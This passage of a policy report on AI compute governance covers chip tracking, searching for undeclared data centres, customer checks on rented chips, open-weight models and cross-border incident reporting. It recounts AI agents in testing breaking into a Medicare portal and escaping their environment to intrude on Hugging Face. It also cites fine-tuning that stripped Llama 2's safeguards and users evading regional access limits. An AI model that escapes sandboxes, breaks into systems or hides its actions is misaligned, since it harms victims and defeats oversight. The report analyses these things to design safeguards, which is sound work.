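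The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. This wording would allow ordinary stock checks if location technology proves unreliable. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia changed course after a scandal over its links to a former Megaspeed executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the scandal as fuelling the push in Congress. Nvidia now plans to require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where their chips are.

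Eastland reports that the software is meant for US government audits. Country C's authority would have no automatic right to the results, even though the chips are on its territory. It could ask for the results as a condition of approving a new data centre, and an international agreement could give every host country a right to them.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Some chips may never have been registered. Wasil and colleagues surveyed ten methods in 2024 and called infrared satellite images particularly promising, because AI chips give off heat that is difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful, but think that looking for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, a satellite image is unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips and may not even distinguish it from a factory.

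Electricity use is also a weak sign of undeclared chips, because many other data centres use as much. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Electricity use is also becoming harder to detect, because each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. After three years, the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

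These figures come from a discussion of large powers, however, and a poor country may be easier to search. If a national grid carries 150 megawatts at its peak, a 6-megawatt customer uses 4 per cent of that, and the electricity company almost certainly knows who it is. Country A's authority could learn more by asking the company than by studying satellite images, unless the site had its own generators.

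Records from suppliers and banks can also help find undeclared chips. A data centre needs transformers, cooling equipment and network cables as well as chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that sell this equipment. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. These records are most useful when they point to the same address as an unexplained gap in the chip accounts.

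Baker and colleagues have more confidence in whistleblowers than in satellites for finding undeclared chips. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and can reveal small sites as well as large ones. How well it works depends on how many people know about a secret site and how loyal they are. An employer could also stop staff from contacting inspectors, so Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff.

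Paying informants also helps. The US financial regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after they exposed misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would offer the same percentages for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers to punish people who report. But an American law can't protect a technician in Country B who reports a project run by that country's government. The technician would need something like the asylum that the MIRI team proposes. Where wages are low, rewards this large could also attract made-up reports, so inspectors would need other evidence before acting on a tip.

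A challenge inspection can settle whether a site holds undeclared chips, but inspectors need a good idea of where to go because they can't search every warehouse in a country.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the monitoring body screens 500 sites around the world, and one of them contains an undeclared AI cluster. Its method flags 90 per cent of sites with such a cluster and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sites without one. These rates are invented, and a real method may do worse.

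- The method has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the one real site.
- It also flags about 25 of the 499 innocent sites (499 × 0.05).
- The chance that any given flag is right is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 24.95), or about 3.5 per cent.

Although the method is fairly accurate, almost all of its flags are false positives because undeclared clusters are so rare. In a country with 20 large industrial sites and no undeclared clusters, the method would have a 64 per cent chance of flagging at least one site.

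A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and the body acts only when both tests flag a site, a flag is correct about 39 per cent of the time, but the chance of catching the real site falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Heat and electricity use would make a poor pair, because a cold-storage warehouse could trigger both. Satellite images and supplier records would be a better pair.

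Narrowing the search first works even better, which is the best argument for counting chips before looking for hidden ones. If the chip accounts show that a large shipment disappeared in a region with only 20 possible sites, the original test would wrongly flag about one of them, and nearly half of its flags would be correct.

Innocent countries need protection from the false alarms that remain. A flag should lead to a private question, with no public accusation and no effect on trade. The government might answer with photographs, an electricity bill or the name of the factory's owner. Baker and colleagues list stronger responses for cases that stay unclear: a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the site, a temporary pause in its computing, and partial penalties. A pause or a penalty would be hard to justify with a satellite image alone. Country A may also have nobody who can interpret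 the evidence against it, so the body should offer an independent expert to work for the accused government.

The body should record how many of its flags turn out to be wrong and share the figure with its members. If other governments knew that 24 of the last 25 flags were wrong, they would be less likely to treat the next one as proof.

### What inspectors learned in Iraq

Iraq is the classic case of a government that declared part of its nuclear activity and hid the rest. It had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting for years. The earlier inspectors had seen only the declared parts of the site.

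In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that closes some of these gaps. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings. But as with the stricter small quantities protocol, each government has to agree separately, and some have refused. An AI agreement should therefore include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start.

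Environmental sampling has no equivalent in AI. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium that a laboratory can find on a cotton swab, but a computer leaves no comparable trace once it has been removed. The IAEA's practice of checking the design of nuclear plants and visiting them during construction transfers more easily. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with data centres to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Visiting only the registered rooms would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha, where inspectors saw only the declared parts of the site.

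### Who inspects, and who sees the results

In a 2026 analysis published through Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an institution. The researchers see this as strong support for a permanent AI inspectorate, but the figure is less than half, and it reflects what governments accepted rather than what worked best. They argue more convincingly, on practical grounds, that hundreds of countries can't easily organise inspections of one another and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

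Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. But all ten clauses protecting spy satellites and similar equipment from interference were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would include similar protection in an AI treaty with many members. This protection would help countries with satellites the most, unless they had to share what they found.

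The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member asked for one in the first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments hesitate to accuse a country backed by a great power. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. With the error rates above, however, this would send inspectors to 25 innocent sites for every guilty one. It would be more sensible to request an explanation automatically, then inspect if the answer was unsatisfactory.

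Recruiting staff could also be a problem. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the three researchers, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chip counting needs few such engineers, because a technician with a list of serial numbers can do most of it. Governments without frontier AI could supply many of the technicians.

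The nuclear test ban offers a model for sharing the results. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but most of its planned network of 337 facilities is already working. The stations detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air and collect radioactive particles, and laboratories analyse the samples. All member states receive the data, so a small country can examine a suspicious event for itself without relying on what a great power chooses to reveal. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force.

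Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar network for AI that would combine data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. It would be easier to deceive because companies and officials would have to supply most of the data and could leave things out, whereas an explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the government cooperates. Much of the data would also be commercially sensitive, but members could still receive national totals and reports of any large gap that remained unexplained after a set period. A country would then learn if 5,000 chips bound for a neighbour had never arrived, which it could not have discovered by itself.

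## Monitoring rented computing and openly released models

Country C's authority could correctly count all 50,000 of the country's chips and still not know what foreign clients were using them for. In Southeast Asia, renting chips to Chinese companies grew into a business worth billions of dollars while host governments had no rule requiring anyone to identify the customers.

### Chinese clients in Southeast Asia

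US export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips since 2022, and many have rented them abroad instead. In March 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there. A year later, Reuters relayed a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working on a much larger project with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. A B200 has more than twice the rated speed of an H100, so the cluster would equal over 80,000 H100s. It could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

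Megaspeed, the Singapore company where Nvidia could not find all the chips, also rented out computing power. Its internal records for 2024 and 2025 list contracts worth $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The records don't identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China.

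According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, Alibaba would first commit to becoming a customer of a company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used the commitment to raise money for Nvidia chips and arranged for a data-centre owner to house them. Alibaba and its customers then used the chips remotely, through cables from Malaysia to Singapore and on to China. The newspaper said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called the claims speculative and said it provided only space, electricity, cooling and connections.

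Much of this was probably lawful, or at least looked lawful, when it began. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia said ByteDance could legally use the Malaysian cluster if the cluster's builders complied with export controls.

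Some limits already existed. In a policy statement, BIS warned companies that they might need permission if they knew that chips would help to train models for Chinese firms. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered any rental in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

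Malaysia had few laws of its own to apply. Since July 2025 exporters have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but importers need no licence and data centres don't have to reveal their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he couldn't see what law would let him investigate companies that bought the chips for their own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

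On 23 November the United States blacklisted seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. The next day Malaysia said it would advise its data centres not to serve them. Malaysia is also drafting a law that would make data centre operators disclose their locations, chip imports, electricity use and largest cloud customers, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

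### How customer checks would work

The draft Malaysian law would give an authority about half of the information it needs. A full system of customer checks has four steps, and the company that controls the chips would carry out most of them.

1. **Identify the client.** The provider records who signed the contract, who owns that company, who is paying and who will use the chips.
2. **Record the computing used.** Providers already measure this for their bills. One H100 running for an hour does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month.
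3. **Flag large training runs.** A client that is likely to pass the limit has to declare what it is doing, and the provider compares the answer with how the chips behave.
4. **Report to the national authority.** The authority adds up the reports from all providers and asks about anything that doesn't fit.

Identifying the client is the hardest step when the client has something to hide. At the Johor site, the company that reportedly ran the chips was Malaysian and its parent was Singaporean. Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex, also a Singapore company, whose immediate parent is, according to company records, Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding. The ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Someone who checked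 only where each company was registered would not have found the link to China. The customer on a contract can also be a sister company of the provider. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's records include about $300 million of cloud agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries.

Providers can often recognise training without reading a client's data. Training keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, with heavy traffic between them. When chips run a model for public use, the load rises and falls with users' daily activity, and most of the traffic goes in and out of the data centre. These signs are enough to justify asking the client about its work, but they aren't conclusive, because a company might process a large archive overnight or mix the two kinds of work on purpose.

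The authority's role matters because a client can split its order among providers. Suppose three subsidiaries of one company each rent 3,500 chips from a different provider in Country C for a month. Each uses about 2.5 million chip-hours, well below the limit, but together they use 7.6 million. No single provider could notice this, but the authority could if all three providers had recorded the same ultimate owner.

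### Who should hold the duty

The host country has the most direct power, since it can send someone to the building and cut off the electricity. But it may not want to use that power if doing so could drive away investment. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), and a minister who asks difficult questions may lose the next project to Thailand. A host also can't see what the same client is renting elsewhere.

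A provider's home government can require its records from every country where it operates, so that government would notice a client renting chips in five of them. But a rule in Singapore would not cover providers based elsewhere, and the host country would learn nothing new unless Singapore shared its findings. Analysts expect Malaysia's data centres to rely more on American cloud companies after the new US rule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). It might then be easier for the US government than for Malaysia's to learn who is using chips in Malaysia.

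Giving both governments the duty covers more cases if they share information, but the Megaspeed case suggests they may not. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation, and Malaysia's prime minister said neither country had sent a formal request. The simplest remedy is for the provider to file the same report, in a common format, with both authorities. This would take the provider little more work than reporting to one government, and neither government could drop a case without the other knowing.

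The law also has to say which company reports. YTL says it rents out space and power and doesn't provide computing, which would leave it with no users to identify. It would make sense to put the main duty on whoever controls the chips and to have the building's owner name its tenants, so that the authority can tell when one hasn't reported.

### Where the US rules stand

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, where companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo will have access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS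 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Country A could never reach this limit. Country B would reach it by renting 38 per cent of its chips to Chinese clients, and Country C by renting 1.5 per cent. The limit is very low for frontier training, since 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A client could still stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites, because BIS adds sites together only if they share resources or workloads.

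The rule applies to both suppliers and data centre operators. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to the listed countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. An operator needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers above the limit, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre is used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid it by asking someone else to do the training. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

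The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, partly because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have granted such powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Even if the rule survives, it depends mainly on who the client is and very little on what the client is making. A Norwegian start-up could rent every chip in Country C to train a model more dangerous than any in existence, and the limit would not apply. The information also goes to Washington, while the hosts bear much of the expense, a point Chai (2026) makes about US controls in general in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*. Banks had already paused about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres before the rule appeared. A host that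 wants to know about dangerous training runs will have to ask every large client, whatever its nationality.

### Models that anyone can download

Customer checks only work on clients who need to rent a lot of chips. People who adapt an open-weight model don't need to rent many, and the models they can download are not far behind the best. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by about four months. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, had earlier cited a lag of about 15 months. Researchers measure the lag in different ways, so it may not have shrunk by quite that much.

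The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, a gain of roughly two percentage points a month. If open models followed the same path four months later, they would score only about eight points lower, so an attacker willing to wait for them would give up little ability.

Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta released in 2023, is old, but figures for both its training and fine-tuning are public. Meta reported that training took about 1.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safeguards from the chat version with one chip and a budget of less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests and kept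 its general abilities. The table assumes a rental price of $2 an hour and chips that run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| | Training the model | Removing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | about 1.7 million hours | at most 100 hours |
| Cost | about $3.4 million | less than $200 |
| Computing used | about 8 × 10²³ FLOP | at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Compared with MIRI's 10²² limit for monitoring | about 80 times the limit | less than 1/200 of the limit |

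A model ten times as large might need ten times the computing, which would still be only a twentieth of MIRI's limit, the strictest proposed. A limit low enough to cover the 2023 experiment would also cover anyone who used a single H100 for 30 hours, including many students. If the developer had left the relevant biology out of the training data, an attacker would have to spend more, because putting it back would take both data and expertise.

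Suppose someone in Country A does the same with a newer model. All 16 chips are on the register, and an inspector has seen each one. The job occupies one chip for a day or two, involves no imports or foreign client, and doesn't noticeably change the electricity bill. If the person rents the chip from a cloud company abroad, the job looks like thousands of others of the same size. Country A can make harmful fine-tuning a crime, but it can't detect it by monitoring chips. The authority would probably learn of it only when somebody reported an attack, if at all.

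### What open models offer poorer countries

The same low cost is the main reason many people in the Global South want open models. CSIS argues that countries without the money to train a large model can take an existing one and adapt it to their own languages and needs. They can then avoid depending on a single foreign supplier and keep sensitive data in the country. CSIS suggests uses in farming, health care and teaching, which are short of staff. A smaller language model is estimated to use less than 20 per cent of the energy of a large one, which helps where electricity is unreliable. For Country A, with 16 chips, an open model is probably the only way to have an AI system under its own control.

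Open models don't remove every barrier to using AI. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and someone still has to pay for chips, power and engineers. Critics of open models also point out that the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama for a possible military tool. Defenders reply that the worst actors would find other means if models were closed. This is true of a well-funded army, but the argument is less convincing for a criminal with $200 to spend.

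The two sides are partly talking about different models. A model that advises on crop disease or tutors students in Swahili doesn't need to be good at virology or breaking into computers. Withholding a few models with proven dangerous abilities would do little harm to these projects, as long as developers kept releasing others. If governments instead stopped all open releases above a fixed level, closed models would keep improving, and poorer countries would again depend on foreign companies for modern AI.

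### Checks before release and limits on access

Testing before release is the only available measure that works before anyone has a copy of the model. Testers should try to remove the safeguards, since anyone who buys a few days' computing can do so, and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. If it could then give substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer should not publish it. One government can do this for the whole world, but it has to be the government of the country where the developer works, usually the United States or China. The American AI plan of July 2025 promotes US open models as the global standard, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed an export control on model parameters that had never been enforced. Country A has no say in either decision. It would gain more from a right to see the test results and object before release than from another inspection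 of its own chips.

Developers can also keep their models closed and refuse to serve certain countries. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does both. According to Axadle Times, its 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes five cases of possible biological misuse by users who had got round its regional restrictions. The cases involved bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and other agents and toxins. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not be sure what they intended.

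Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is only five or six requests per account per day, so each account would look like an ordinary user's. Anthropic is making these claims about a competitor, and outsiders cannot easily check them. If the claims are right, a regional ban stops casual users but not organised ones. Anthropic could at least close the accounts once it found them, which the developer of an openly released model cannot do because its users don't need accounts.

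Anyone who depends on a closed model can lose access to it. Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended for 18 days in 2026. A clinic in Country A that had built its service on a model like this would need a substitute at once, whatever the reason for the suspension, and the obvious candidate is an open model running on local chips. The argument for open models gets stronger the more often foreign companies or governments interrupt access to closed ones.

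Defences in the receiving country work against every model, including those that people downloaded years ago. The country can repair software, block payments, and require companies that make custom DNA to check what customers order. Country A has fewer people to do this than richer countries and would need help. But open models lag behind closed ones, which gives it some time to prepare. When testers find that a closed model can break into a common type of hospital system, defenders may have about four months before an open model can do the same, but Country A can use that time only if somebody tells it what the testers found.

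## Reporting AI incidents between countries

Nobody in Australia trains frontier models, but the country has a large cyber intelligence agency, an AI Safety Institute and a close alliance with the United States. Australia still took almost three months to learn that an American company's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a government website. A poorer country would have been even less likely to find out.

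### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

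In November, a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news travelled. All times are Australian.

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
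- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm, and take the portal offline at 6 pm.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear about it.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public.

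The flawed portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Australian officials then took five or six days to get the portal offline.

A duty to report within 24 hours would have removed nearly all of the 29-day delay, but it couldn't have helped during the first 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The agent itself probably did no further damage during the 29 days, since OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, but anyone else could have used the same flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is even roughly right, a month's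 delay gives attackers far more time than they need.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without its email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. OpenAI now gives notice before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, helped by new monitoring that raises an alarm during tests. Faster detection of this kind would do more to shorten the first 54 days than any reporting deadline.

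The duty to report incidents has to begin with the developer, which has both the records and the chips to search them. Information Age reported that OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Country A couldn't search those records with its 16 chips even if OpenAI handed them over.

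The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its own review but did not publish the findings. One recommendation is to consider compulsory AI safety reports with a deadline, covering misaligned behaviour (actions the developer didn't intend) as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The bill should reach parliament in 2027, and until then companies can choose whether to notify the government, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government hasn't yet said what will count as an incident or how fast a company must report it.

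### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI found the June breach of the Medicare portal in a review it began after another incident. In that incident, in July, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, but OpenAI held the records needed to identify the attacker. A reporting system should be able to combine such information quickly.

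The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, made the intrusion the subject of its first brief. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that an unwanted goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cyber security, but it worries more that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It warns that a local failure could spread across borders, though it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

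If agents learn to hide their actions, developers will miss some incidents in their own records. Reports from victims would then matter more, including those from countries that have never dealt with an AI company. The panel recommends learning from incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cyber security. But the rules on disease outbreaks are the closest model for reporting between governments.

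### How governments report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its members rewrote them in 2005, after China had taken about three months to tell the WHO about the first outbreak of SARS. The older version required reports of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The current rules work in six steps.

1. **A contact point.** Each government names an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.
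2. **Assessment.** Local health workers pass on reports of unusual illness, and national officials should assess urgent ones within 48 hours.
3. **Criteria.** Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. Two yeses mean that they must report it. Smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza require a report in every case.
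4. **Notice.** The contact point informs the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and keeps sending details.
5. **Verification.** The WHO can also follow up news stories and other unofficial sources. If it asks a government about one, the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
6. **Warning and response.** The WHO informs other governments. Its director-general can declare an international emergency, on the advice of experts, and recommend what countries should do.

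The regulations also require every country to build the capacities it needs for this, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Governments score themselves each year on a scale up to 100. Many have also invited outside experts to assess them, on a separate scale from 1 to 5.

### Scores, delays and travel bans

Countries had until 2012 to build these capacities, with extensions in some cases. By the end of 2014, only about a third had told the WHO they had. Governments of richer countries generally score themselves higher, with averages of roughly 50 out of 100 in Africa and about 75 in Europe. A high score does not guarantee a good response. The Global Health Security Index, a separate rating by outside researchers, ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019, and both had very high death rates in the first year of Covid-19.

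Outbreak reports have often come late, either because nobody had identified the disease or because officials who knew of cases didn't report them promptly. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but doctors there didn't identify the virus until March 2014, so the government had nothing to report. In Wuhan, doctors and officials knew about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019. The WHO learned of it from public sources on 31 December, asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. Training and laboratories help with the first kind of delay, but governments that prefer to keep quiet need an incentive to report. OpenAI's delays of 54 and 29 days correspond fairly well to these two kinds.

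South Africa's experience in 2021 gave governments a reason not to report problems to other countries. Its scientists identified a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, later named Omicron, and the country informed the WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the following day, and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries in the region the day after that. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the variant was already in Europe when the flights stopped.

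The regulations didn't prevent this. A government that blocks travel has to give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Woods (2026) describes the regulations as a way to share information "without fear of ostracism or reprisal", but admits they are flawed. That was the intention, but Omicron showed that a reporting country has little protection when other governments are frightened.

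### A procedure for AI incidents

An AI agreement could copy the contact points and the simple criteria, but it would need to change who reports and when the time limit for reporting begins.

**What to report.** Governments should always report three kinds of event: an AI system enters computers in another country without permission, a model's parameters are stolen or start running outside its developer's control, or a model gives someone substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. They would have to report any other event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes: Was the harm serious, or could it easily have been? Did the system do something its developer hadn't intended? Could the same thing happen in another country? Does another government need to act? This rule would cover many near misses and avoid relying on severity alone. Relying on severity would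 have been a mistake in the Medicare breach, which officials there marked as "low impact" and described as having no regulatory implications.

The developer should report first if its own system was involved, because it has the records. A victim should report an attack even if it doesn't know who was behind it, and a host country should report any misuse it finds in its data centres. A developer would send the same notice to the affected country's contact point, its own government and the international body. Sending it only through the developer's government would be simpler, but that government might delay a notice that embarrassed a leading company. With a published list of contact points, OpenAI would not have had to write to an inbox for tips.

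Under the health regulations, the 24 hours for reporting start only after the assessment, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. For AI incidents, the 24 hours should start when the developer has good reason to suspect one. The first notice could be a few lines long, with an update after three days and a full report after 30. Some notices would be false alarms, but withdrawing them through a set procedure would do much less harm than leaving other countries uninformed for a month.

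The details of an unrepaired flaw stay confidential, since only the affected organisation and its contact point need them. Other governments need to know what kind of system is at risk and how to protect it, but not who the victim was. The body could publish a summary once repairs are complete.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they usually escape a penalty. The Australian parliamentary committee wants a narrower protection, under which regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of what it had to report, but could still punish it on evidence from their own investigation, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The government review also raised a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Without the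 committee's protection, that offence might encourage lawyers to advise companies to stay silent.

Countries that report incidents also need protection. If Country A reported that someone there had used an open model to attack a foreign bank, cloud companies might close every account in the country. An agreement could forbid members from cutting off a country's chips, cloud services or models merely because it reported an incident. A member imposing an emergency restriction would have to give written reasons within 48 hours, and the restriction would end after 14 days unless the body found it still necessary. Under this rule, the Omicron travel bans would have expired in mid-December. Britain did lift its ban then, but the American ban lasted until 31 December.

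Governments can easily overreact to an AI risk too. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after someone reported a way round the models' safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The procedure above would at least have given foreign contact points a warning and an explanation.

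### Medicare hour by hour

The table applies the procedure to the Medicare case, starting when OpenAI recorded the breach.

| Time since OpenAI recorded the breach | Under the procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
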